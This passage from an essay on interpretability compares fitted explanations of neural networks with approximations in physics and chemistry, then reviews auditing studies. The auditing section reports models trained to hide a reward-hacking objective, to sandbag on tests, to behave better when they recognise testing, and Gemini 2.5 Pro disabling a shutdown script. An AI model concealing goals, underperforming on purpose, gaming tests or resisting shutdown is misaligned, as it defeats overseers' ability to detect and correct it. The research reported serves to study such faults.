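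So the networks connect charge with attraction and repulsion, as a chemist would. But Boltz-1 is one of the networks that left a positively charged version of ATP in a positively charged pocket. A network can respond to charge in one setting and give it far too little weight in another, and a list of the concepts inside it wouldn't show this inconsistency.

The networks also organise their pair tables in similar ways. After a linear conversion, hairpin states from OpenFold changed ESMFold's prediction in about 15% of cases, compared with 22% for ESMFold's own states. Lu and colleagues caution that some patched structures had broken chains or overlapping atoms. The experiment does not show that a real protein would take the new shape.

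*AlphaInterp* tested AlphaFold 3 on 400 proteins published after its training data ended. With alignments of related sequences, the model's predictions had a mean TM-score of 0.94 against the experimental structures. Without the alignments, the mean fell to 0.54, barely above the level at which two structures usually share a fold.

Ten relatives that matched the target at 30–60% of positions were enough to give predictions with a mean TM-score of 0.92 against those from the full alignment. Close relatives, with more than 80% of residues the same, hardly helped, and sequences from unrelated proteins didn't help. A likely reason is that close relatives have had little time to change. When a residue has stayed the same in a distant relative, selection has probably removed the alternatives, which suggests that the residue matters to the structure.

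Feldman and Skolnick conclude from their study that AlphaFold 3 works more like a system for recognising known folds than one that derives a shape from physics. This fits its insensitivity to damaging mutations. But AlphaFold 3 was trained mostly on proteins with alignments, so its failure without them doesn't show what it does when it has them. This evidence is also an outcome check, because anyone who can change the input and compare predictions with experiments could have found it without looking inside the network.

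The internal measurements did add information. When Feldman and Skolnick altered a protein's sequence, the internal states, like the predicted structure, changed little until more than 40% of the residues were different. The final step, which places the atoms, therefore does not hide the damage. For 46 pairs of structures in which the same stretch of chain takes two different folds, AlphaFold 3 predicted nearly the same fold twice, but its internal distance estimates were less certain there than elsewhere in the proteins, which could be a useful warning. In another test, they copied the pair table of an almost perfectly predicted protein into badly predicted ones, and the distance estimates became much more certain. Because the proteins were unrelated, this certainty was not evidence about the protein being predicted.

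Their probes did worse than those of Lu and colleagues, recovering distances between residues with an R² of 0.47 from the last layers, compared with about 0.9 in the other three networks. The studies used different proteins and procedures, so the gap may reflect the measurements more than the networks.

Mehta (2026), in *Neural spectroscopy of AlphaFold2 reveals encoded protein conformational landscapes*, altered the network's weights instead of its states, slightly blurring and weakening them in more and more blocks of AlphaFold 2. As the changes spread, the predicted structure of ubiquitin, a small and thoroughly studied protein, lost its contacts in the order known from laboratory experiments, while random noise of the same strength only destroyed the structure. This suggests that the network learned something about stability as well as shape. But the method failed to produce the second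 fold of a protein that switches between two, and five versions of AlphaFold 2 gave five different predictions for a protein with no fixed shape. Without the experiments on ubiquitin, nobody could have known which of these results to believe.

### A network that predicted orbits without gravity

Unlike folding, planetary motion has a short law to compare a network with. Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems with Newton's laws and trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, even for solar systems outside its training data.

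They then trained the network a little further, this time to output the gravitational force on a planet, on the reasoning that a network that had learned Newton's mechanics should need few examples. Its forces were poor. They applied symbolic regression to the forces it predicted in five samples of solar systems, and got a different law each time:

| Sample | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
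| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search was not at fault, since the same procedure returned Newton's law for every sample when Vafa and colleagues gave another model the true masses, positions and velocities.

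This control had an advantage, however, because positions contain almost no information about a planet's mass, which cancels out of the planet's motion as the pendulum's does. The force is proportional to that mass, so even a network that had learned gravity could not have predicted the size of the force on an unfamiliar planet. Its predictions should still have fallen with the square of the distance, but three of the five formulas don't contain the distance. In a broader test, Vafa and colleagues trained the network on 100 small artificial tasks that depended on masses, positions and velocities. It often gave similar answers for very different situations and different answers for similar ones.

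*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of how a network can predict orbits so well without gravity. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, and the network began training with no information about which intervals were neighbours. It never fully learned their layout. A probe recovered positions with an R² of only 0.86, which was too inaccurate for calculating distances, and therefore gravity.

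Liu, Sanborn and colleagues therefore gave their own networks ordinary coordinates, with a little noise during training to stop errors from building up. They also varied how many past positions the network could use. Newton's laws need only two, because over a short time step Δt

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

and gravity supplies the acceleration. In a network limited to two positions, a probe recovered the force almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.999. In a network with 100 positions, the R² for the force was about 0.9, while a probe for the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse reached 0.998. That network had apparently fitted an ellipse to the past and continued it, as Johannes Kepler did before Newton. It also made better forecasts, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

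Selecting for forecast accuracy would thus have picked the network without the general law. The two-position limit worked because the researchers already knew Newton's law, and someone looking for an unknown law wouldn't know what limit to impose. The test was also simpler than Vafa's. Every simulation had the same central mass, so the test can't show whether the network had learned how force depends on mass. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues expect the force-based network to perform better in unfamiliar situations, but they did not test this.

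### When a recovered model counts as understanding

Newton's law and Kepler's ellipses are both short and readable, and both predict where a planet will be, but only Newton's law still works if the Sun's mass changes. One can work out from it in two lines that if the Sun suddenly lost half its mass, a planet on a circular orbit would be moving at exactly escape speed. The ellipse fitted to the planet's earlier positions would still predict a circle. A recovered model must predict correctly in cases like this, which its data did not cover, and a person must be able to see from the model why its prediction is right.

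The five laws from Vafa's network fail by this standard, although anyone can read them and evaluate them on a calculator. They also fail a simpler requirement, that a law should stay the same when the sample changes. Researchers can check this without knowing the true law by repeating the search on different data.

The recovered model must also describe the process that produces the result, and testing this takes an intervention. Climate scientists remove the ice in a simulation and see whether the Arctic still warms faster than the rest of the planet. Lu and colleagues change the charge inside a network and see whether the strands move apart. In both cases the simple model predicted the outcome beforehand and could have been wrong.

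Intervening on a network, however, tests an explanation of the network, and that explanation must also agree with experiments on proteins if it is to explain them. Lu and colleagues suggest where to begin. A protein on the surface of the influenza virus changes shape in more acidic surroundings, and particular histidine residues affect how readily it does so. Researchers could alter the charge of those residues inside a folding network and compare the predicted change of shape with laboratory measurements.

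## How an interpretation of a neural network approximates it

An interpretation of a language model is a simplified stand-in for it, as Hagan's formula is for SABR. A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Nobody can follow all the arithmetic behind these probabilities, so researchers build something more readable that gives roughly the same probabilities. Users of Hagan's formula can find out which effects it neglects, how large its errors are, and at which strikes and maturities it fails. Users of an interpretation need to know the same kinds of things, but they have less information to work with, because researchers usually fit an interpretation to the model instead of deriving it.

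### Building a readable stand-in

Anthropic published one of the most fully developed methods in two papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight model.

Haiku keeps a long list of numbers for each token in its input and updates the lists in each layer. A part called attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a block of artificial neurons processes each token's list separately. Most neurons respond to many unrelated things, so knowing which ones are active explains little.

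Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to do the neurons' work with more readable parts. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a network's internal state from a few features. A transcoder uses a few features to predict what a block of neurons will output from what goes into it, so it imitates a step of the computation. At layer ℓ,

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) × x(ℓ))

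ŷ(ℓ) = the sum of W_dec(k→ℓ) × a(k) over all layers k up to ℓ

Here x(ℓ) is a token's list of numbers when it reaches layer ℓ, and a(ℓ) gives the strengths of the features there. JumpReLU sets strengths below a threshold to zero. The prediction of the neurons' output, ŷ(ℓ), can use features from every earlier layer. Without this, nearly identical features for the same concept tend to appear in successive layers. Training reduces the squared error of the predictions and penalises active features. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active on a typical token.

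Replacing the neurons with the features gives a replacement model. It makes errors at every layer, and these build up because each layer works on the faulty output of the ones before. For any one prompt, the researchers can correct the errors by adding error terms. If the neurons output 5.0 at some point and the features give 4.2, the error term is 0.8. The researchers also fix the attention at what it was when Haiku processed the prompt. The resulting local replacement model gives exactly Haiku's output on that prompt.

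That match is not evidence for the interpretation, because the error terms would produce it even if the features were useless. It also holds for only one input. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses a similar method, notes that the error terms are specific to the input.

With attention and errors fixed, the input to each feature is a sum, to which each earlier feature contributes its strength multiplied by a weight. Suppose a feature for "say Austin" gets 1.5 from a "Texas" feature, 0.9 from a "say a capital" feature and 0.6 from an error term. Its input is 3.0, and the interpretation explains 80% of it. An attribution graph is a diagram of all these contributions, from the tokens of the prompt to the answer.

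Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and these combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The graph also has a more direct route to the answer. Even for a short prompt, the full graph can have millions of connections, so the researchers remove the least influential parts. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and the behaviour explained by about 20%. They then group related features by hand.

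### What the graph leaves out

The small-angle formula for a pendulum neglects an effect because it is small, whereas Ameisen and colleagues neglected how attention works because their method couldn't yet handle it, and what they left out isn't always small. In one test, Haiku was given a text that mentioned Aunt Sally and later ended with "Aunt", and it continued with "Sally". The graph shows that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not why attention went to that word, presumably because "Aunt" came just before it. In another test, Haiku chose option B in a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer to features that were active on the right option, but didn't show how Haiku had identified 1945 as right.

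The error terms are the other large omission. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware in a request written in scrambled capitals, and Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, which have no inputs in the graph, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to the words that caused it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports that, for sparse autoencoders, researchers could predict much of an error's size and direction from the model's internal state. Errors this predictable are more like the suspected fault in the SABR simulator than like random scatter that averages out.

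By default, the graphs also leave out inactive features, which can matter. Haiku has "can't answer" features that familiar names suppress. To explain why Haiku invented an answer, researchers would need to know why those features were inactive.

Lindsey and colleagues write that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from those prompts, so they are a poor guide to what a new prompt will yield.

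### Fraction of loss recovered

The usual measure of fidelity starts from the loss, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability a model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. Researchers measure the loss three times: with the original model, with the stand-in inserted into it, and with the component it imitates set to zero. *SAEBench* (2025) gives a formula equivalent to

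fraction of loss recovered = (loss with component removed − loss with stand-in) / (loss with component removed − original loss)

If the loss is 2.0 for the original network, 2.2 with the stand-in and 7.0 with the component removed, the score is (7.0 − 2.2) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 4.8 / 5.0, or 96%.

The score is high mainly because removing the component raises the loss so much. With the component removed, the loss is 7.0 and the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 0.1%, compared with 13.5% for the original model and 11.1% with the stand-in. If removal had raised the loss only to 3.0, the same stand-in would have scored 80%.

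The gap of 0.2 is also larger than it looks, because developers use enormous amounts of computing to reduce loss slightly. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) inserted an autoencoder with 16 million features into GPT-4. It recovered 98.2% of the loss, but GPT-4 with the autoencoder predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing.

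Figures in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) allow a similar comparison for Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes:

| Model | Original loss | Loss with autoencoder inserted |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 4.540 | 4.716 |
| Pythia-160M | 3.953 | 4.112 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.190 | 3.298 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.967 | 3.205 |

The number in each model's name is its parameter count, in millions or billions. With the autoencoder inserted, the largest model does slightly worse than the intact 1.4B model, which is about a fifth of its size. The smaller models lose much less of their lead. Inserting the autoencoder raised the loss by 0.08 to 0.24 across the nine models tested.

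Another problem is that the loss measures how well the model predicts text with the stand-in, not how closely those predictions match the model's own. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports an autoencoder that recovered 103% of the loss, so the model predicted text better with the stand-in than without it. The improvement may be useful, but it means the stand-in is not a perfect copy. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is a better test of fidelity because it is zero only if the model gives every possible next token the same probability with the stand-in as without it.

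### Other measures of fidelity

Researchers can also measure how often the replacement model and the original give the same next token the highest probability. Ameisen and colleagues found that they agreed about 50% of the time for a small 18-layer test model, using 10 million features and no error terms. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% for its smallest model. The two figures are hard to compare. Ameisen and colleagues used varied text and excluded easy tokens by counting only those that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The later study used prompts from one narrow task, an AI agent's use of its memory. Agreement depends on the prompts as much as on the replacement model, just as the error of a pendulum formula depends on the angle, so a figure means little without its test set.

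*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines two scores that describe how much of an attribution graph consists of error terms. Completeness is the share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens, averaged with more weight on influential nodes. The "say Austin" node's share was 80%. Replacement is the share of paths from prompt to answer that never pass through an error term.

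The replacement score is lower because errors accumulate along a path. If features supply 80% of the input at every step, about 64% of the influence remains after two steps and 51% after three. For one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder. With an ordinary transcoder for each layer, completeness was almost the same at 0.78, but replacement fell to 0.37. This is probably because ordinary transcoders produce longer paths, which on another prompt averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 2.3 for the cross-layer transcoder. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes open software for training cross-layer transcoders, reports a completeness of about 0.95 and a replacement score of about 0.8 on two much smaller models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B.

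High fidelity is also of little use if the stand-in is no simpler than the model. Gao and colleagues point out that an autoencoder with unlimited features could rebuild every internal state perfectly by giving each state its own feature. That autoencoder would be a lookup table and would not help anyone understand the model.

### The right output by another route

A replacement model can match the original model's output but compute it differently. Ameisen and colleagues give an example from a prompt about capitals. With per-layer transcoders, features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthen each other over several layers. A cross-layer transcoder collapses such chains into single features, which makes the graph easier to read. But if the model actually uses these chains, the simpler graph misdescribes its computation.

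To test for this, the researchers change features inside the original model. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence, because the answer came from Haiku and could have been different. Other results from the same experiments are weaker evidence. If feature A excites feature B in the graph, suppressing A will weaken B almost automatically because of how the researchers make the change, so only the effects further along and the final answer test the graph.

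Some of these tests succeed only partly. For 36 + 59, the graph shows one route for the last digit and others for the approximate size. Suppressing the features for a final 6 made Haiku answer 98, as if it had kept the approximate size and taken the last digit from 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a final 9 should have given 92, with the last digit from 6 + 6, but Haiku answered 91.

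Ameisen and colleagues also compared the local replacement model with the original more broadly, by making the same small changes to both. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is identical). The differences grew with every further layer, more in the size of the effects than in their direction. Ameisen and colleagues liken the local model to a Taylor approximation, which replaces a curve with a simpler one that matches it at a chosen point. For the local model, that point is a single prompt. Bernoulli's correction to the pendulum is also a Taylor approximation, and it too becomes less accurate farther from the point where it is exact.

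Reproducing the neurons' output more accurately doesn't guarantee a closer approximation of the whole model. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the most active of a model's own neurons in each layer and trained a simple linear correction for the rest. Their version reproduced the neurons' output much less accurately than transcoders did, but its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model was lower. Some of what transcoders reproduce therefore seems to have little effect on the model's behaviour.

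They also trained transcoders twice from different random starting weights. Of a million features, only about 22,000 had a close match in the other run, and about half of those corresponded to a single neuron. This is a milder version of the problem with Vafa's orbit network, which gave a different law of gravity for each sample. It is milder because two different sets of features could both describe the model usefully, and because the matched features, about 2% of the total, accounted for about 14% of all activity.

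Natural language autoencoders, another recent tool from Anthropic, use one copy of a model to turn an internal state into a few phrases of English and a second copy to rebuild the state from those phrases. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) reports that the rebuilt states capture 60–80% of the variation in the originals, but objects that a description can contain enough information to identify a state while being wrong about what the state does. The objection is right about the 60–80% score, which compares lists of numbers and doesn't test whether a description is true. But researchers have also changed a description of a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" and shifted the model's state by the corresponding difference. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that such experiments show a causal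 link, but not that the English wording is the correct account of it.

They make a similar point about replacement models. The explanation directly explains the replacement, and researchers then extend it to the original network, much as biologists extend results from fruit flies to people. Climate scientists can check a mechanism at each level of their hierarchy of models, but there are usually no intermediate models between a replacement model and the original network.

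### How this differs from the four sciences

Weather forecasters had Charney's theory before they had fuller simulations, and option traders had Black–Scholes before they had neural networks. There was no readable account of language models to lose when they became large, so interpretability researchers have to build the first one. Lindsey and colleagues call the field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that researchers are still looking for the right concepts.

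This makes a wrong interpretation harder to recognise. A trader can reject a simulated smile with the wrong slope, but someone reading a list of features has no comparable expectation. Arithmetic is an exception, because Ameisen and colleagues could test every feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They found many mistakes in the labels they had based on examples of text. For instance, they had labelled a feature as representing any sum ending in 5, when it represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They expect labels to be less reliable in subjects such as harmful requests, where no complete test exists.

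On the other hand, researchers can read and change every number inside a network they have access to and rerun it on exactly the same input, which no one can do with the atmosphere. They can also always get the model's exact output, so they can check an interpretation's predictions against it on any prompt.

Developers can change a network to make it easier to interpret. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes language models trained with nearly all their weights held at zero, so that small groups of the remaining connections account for particular abilities. These models perform worse than ordinary ones of the same size and need much more computing to train, and it remains difficult to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

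The most serious difference is that an interpretation usually has no derived limit on its error. The derivations of the pendulum and SABR formulas show where those formulas become unreliable. Researchers can learn how large a replacement model's error terms are on a new prompt only by running the original model. Barez and colleagues list as a possible research direction a mathematical limit on how far a stand-in's internal computation can differ from the original's.

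*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) is a partial exception. It turns an interpretation into a proof that a network's performance is at least a certain level, assuming the worst about everything the interpretation doesn't explain. Suppose the explained part of a network gives the right answer a score of 5 and every wrong answer at most 2. If the unexplained part can change any score by at most 1, the right answer still scores at least 4 and the wrong answers at most 3, so the right answer always wins. If the unexplained part can change scores by 2, a wrong answer could score 4 and the right answer 3, so the proof fails. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that a tighter guarantee tends to need a longer proof. This is the old trade-off between accuracy and readability, but here both can be measured. The guarantee is about the network's performance,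 so it limits the interpretation's error only indirectly.

Other researchers hope to derive approximations from the mathematics of training. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues that such a theory is already emerging and calls it "learning mechanics". Part of the evidence is that theorists can solve certain limiting cases, which show how learning works more generally. The paper compares interpretability to biology and learning mechanics to physics, and expects each to help the other. Solved limits would give interpretability researchers known answers to check against, which they mostly lack. But a theory of how networks learn in general might still not explain why Haiku completed one sentence with "Austin", just as the theory of why proteins fold did not reveal their shapes.

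## Whether interpretations help people catch errors in AI systems

An interpretation without a derived limit on its error is still useful if it helps people find faults they would otherwise miss. Researchers test this by planting a fault in a model and asking others to look for it.

### A hidden objective

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models, the networks that help train chatbots by scoring their answers. They first trained the model on invented documents about these flaws. One document claimed that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate. They then rewarded the model for exploiting some of the flaws, and it began to exploit others that had appeared only in the documents. They also trained it to conceal this when questioned.

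Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send it prompts, and failed. The successful teams examined sparse-autoencoder features, searched the training data and tried unusual prompts. Because they had both the weights and the data, it's unclear from this exercise how much the interpretability tools helped. The training data also contained documents describing the fault, which auditors of an ordinary model can't count on.

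The UK AI Security Institute and its partners ran a harder game on sandbagging, which means concealing an ability during a test (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). One team prepared five models, two that sandbagged and three harmless ones with odd habits. The auditors spent up to 160 person-hours studying the models' answers and internal states, and classified only one model correctly. They missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three harmless models. A linear probe did identify a real sandbagger, but it also gave false alarms, and the auditors couldn't tell which warnings to trust. In a second phase they could also train the models, and they classified two correctly, no better than the two or three expected from random guessing.

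### Comparing tools on 56 models

People can't look for the same fault twice, so each game needs new auditors. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent instead. They built 56 models for it to investigate, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

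With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most useful addition was a helper model that wrote many varied openings for the audited model to continue, which raised the rate to 58.0%. This method uses only the model's outputs, and all the tools that read or alter internal states did worse. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall. Steering the models towards honesty cut the rate to 22.3%, partly because the steered models admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent followed these false leads.

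Sparse autoencoders did help in one case, where the hidden behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation. In one version of the model, the agent found this behaviour in only 1 of 16 runs by chatting alone. When it could also see the model's features, several of which concerned regulation and AI governance, it asked about policy and succeeded in 8 runs. With the helper's varied openings, it succeeded in 15. In another case, the hidden behaviour was cheating on programming tests and the features pointed to programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. The agent, Haiku 4.5, is a small model, and a stronger one might have followed the clue.

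The tools' value also depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had planted the behaviour. Internal tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned the behaviour from documents and received the milder of two kinds of training against confessing. On models that received the stronger kind, the tools lowered it by almost 4 percentage points.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that versions with the same quirk showed it about equally often. One tool they tested, an activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal states. It identified the quirk 41% of the time on average. They then trained new models only on the quirky models' answers.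 The new models showed the quirks about as often, but the oracle identified them only 16% of the time. A tool's high score on planted faults may therefore depend as much on how the faults were planted as on how good the tool is.

The strongest results in the study generally came from comparing a model with an earlier version that lacked the quirk, but auditors of a new frontier model often have no such version.

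### Errors that nobody planted

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for errors that no one had planted. In one example, they asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain code with a function called randomNum, whose inputs were named max and min. The function multiplies max by a random number between 0 and 1, rounds down and adds min. With inputs of 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma wrongly gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the inputs a and b, it made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, so the names had evidently caused the error.

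An automated system found thousands of such behaviours and tested edits to the prompt that might change them. Karvonen and colleagues then asked another model, Claude Opus 4.8, to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour, either from the conversation alone or with access to activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders as well. None of the three tools improved its predictions. They also didn't help when other companies' models made the predictions, or after Claude Fable 5 had spent a night trying to improve how the predictor used them.

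The tools' descriptions usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that caused it, but they almost never connected the two. The natural language autoencoder's output stated the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. The same kinds of tool may succeed in auditing games because a planted quirk tends to show up as a concept unrelated to the conversation, whereas the cause of a natural error is usually in the prompt already, among many things that have no effect.

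The test let the predictor read internal states but not change them, so it excluded the most convincing interpretability experiments, such as replacing the Texas features in Haiku. One can also answer the test's questions without an interpretation, by editing the prompt and running the model. Karvonen and colleagues treat the result as a bad sign for harder questions that can't be answered by rerunning the model, such as whether it behaved well only because it had recognised a test.

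### Cheaper methods

An interpretability tool that finds errors may still not be worth using if a method that takes less work finds as many. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline had appeared on a front page, and trained classifiers to do them from a language model's internal states. Some classifiers used the raw numbers and others used sparse-autoencoder features. If the features are the model's concepts, they should help most when there are few examples or some labels are wrong.

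Researchers tested whether adding a classifier built on sparse-autoencoder features would help someone who already picked the best of five ordinary methods on a validation set. On average it didn't, whether data were plentiful, scarce or unbalanced. When labels were wrong, a direct comparison with an ordinary classifier also showed no advantage. When the test questions differed in style or language from the training ones, the classifiers that used features often did worse. The features also seemed to reveal mistakes in the datasets, but simple methods found much the same mistakes. These tests covered only concepts that people had already named, so they leave open whether the features help people discover unexpected ones.

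Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, compared an AI auditor with a purpose-written program. They trained eight models on data from a stroke trial to predict death or disability, then planted one flaw in each of 24 copies. Some copies underestimated the risk for a subgroup, enough to turn a 50% risk into 27%. Others reversed the effect of a known risk factor or added an abrupt jump in predicted risk at some age, blood pressure or delay. The auditor, GPT-6 Astra, could only query the models for predictions. It found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs, missing only the smallest reversal, while the program found all 24 flaws.

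The program had an advantage because its writers knew the three kinds of flaw and gave it a list of established risk factors. It could find a reversed factor just by checking its sign. But the auditor's instructions also named the kinds of problem to report, so neither result shows what happens when nobody knows what to look for.

The AI auditor also wrote a formula imitating each model. These formulas were very accurate (average R² of 0.976), but they had a median of 128 terms, too many for a doctor to take in at a glance. When Liu and Yang also gave the auditor the weights of two neural networks, its formulas for those networks were hardly more accurate (0.951 with the weights, 0.947 without).

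They also asked the auditor for unexpected relationships in the unflawed models. It listed 601, and 11% of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of random pairs of inputs. An accurate description of a model includes the noise the model has learned, so it can still be wrong about patients.

### What people do with an explanation

In most of these tests, an AI agent looked for the errors. Studies of people have been discouraging. In a 2023 study by Jabbour and colleagues, 457 clinicians diagnosed patients from case descriptions with an AI model's help. A deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by about 11 percentage points. When they also saw images showing which parts of an X-ray had influenced the model, the loss was about 9 points, which was not a significant improvement.

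*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments on 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a formula that added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Some saw the formula and its predictions, while others saw only the same predictions. People who saw a short version of the formula were better at guessing what it would predict.

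People who could see the model's formula were not better at catching its mistakes. The formula priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high, since the bathrooms alone added over a million dollars. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who couldn't. Seeing the formula made no difference in the third experiment, where people had estimated every price before they saw the model. In the last experiment, the researchers told some participants that the apartment was unusual. Those participants corrected the price more, and seeing the formula made no difference among them.

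The last experiment comes close to the one suggested earlier for option traders, because it varied the formula and the warning separately. The warning helped, but the formula didn't help even people who had been warned. As with the faulty calculators, the main problem seems to be that people didn't check. The experiment also differs from the traders' case because the formula on the screen was the faulty model itself. To see that it was wrong, people had to know already that a third bathroom adds little to a one-bedroom apartment. Hagan's formula can expose a bad SABR simulation because Hagan and colleagues derived it without using that simulation. An interpretation fitted to a network isn't independent of the network in this way, so readers can use it to catch an error only if they already know how the network should behave.

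*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several studies in which written explanations made people agree with an AI more often, whether or not it was right. It also cites Fok and Weld's argument that explanations rarely improve decisions because they don't help people verify the answer. But a fact-checking study in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found no such increase in over-reliance. Participants' comments suggest that they often used the evidence, which they could check for themselves, to recognise explanations that were persuasive but misleading.

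People may also not look at explanations when they most need to. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* describes a simulated intensive care unit where doctors rejected unsafe AI advice more often than safe advice, but did not always reject it. They looked at unsafe advice for longer than safe advice, but did not spend more time on the explanations that came with it.

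### What interpretability should aim at

Researchers disagree about what to conclude from such results, partly because they want different things from interpretability. The most ambitious aim is a full, readable account of a network. Chris Olah, one of the field's founders, has compared the task to recovering a program's logic from its compiled code, and *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes the promise as "to fully uncover the computations of neural networks". This aim is attractive for error detection because only a full account could rule out a hidden fault.

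None of the four sciences ever had such an account of a large computation, and forecasters manage with Charney's much simpler theory. But the benefits of basic research are hard to foresee. A commenter on the Google DeepMind post discussed below argues that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world.

In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up a full account of how models work as its main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* proposes judging partial tools by whether they help with a concrete task, and trying the simplest method first. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, measuring progress by how accurately they rebuilt a model's internal states. It later concluded that it had learned little from this measure about what the autoencoders were useful for. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, explained the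 change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), and told Robert Wiblin in an interview that he thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead.

The team's main example is an error that ordinary testing had missed. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that the model's rate of misbehaviour on existing tests had dropped to zero, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. When the researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's internal states, the rate rose to about 8%. They needed only one direction, found by a simple method, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

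Sometimes the simplest method doesn't involve internal states at all. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down, the team read the reasoning that the model had written out, and guessed that it was confused by conflicting instructions. They made clear in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, and the model then always complied. Such written reasoning is another readable account, and it is becoming less complete as models improve, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) and to Wang and colleagues (November 2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*

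Most of the useful formulas in the four sciences were partial tools of this sort. Chemists, for instance, use a warning test for suspect densities that explains very little about a molecule but helps them decide when to distrust a result. Quantum chemistry also shows the danger of judging by a score, since some fitted functionals improved on the standard energies while their densities got worse. The DeepMind team recognises this risk and gives the example of a lie detector that does well on a benchmark but misses real deception because it catches only explicit admissions. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, the blogger yogesh calls the team's position unstable and argues that researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving the metric.

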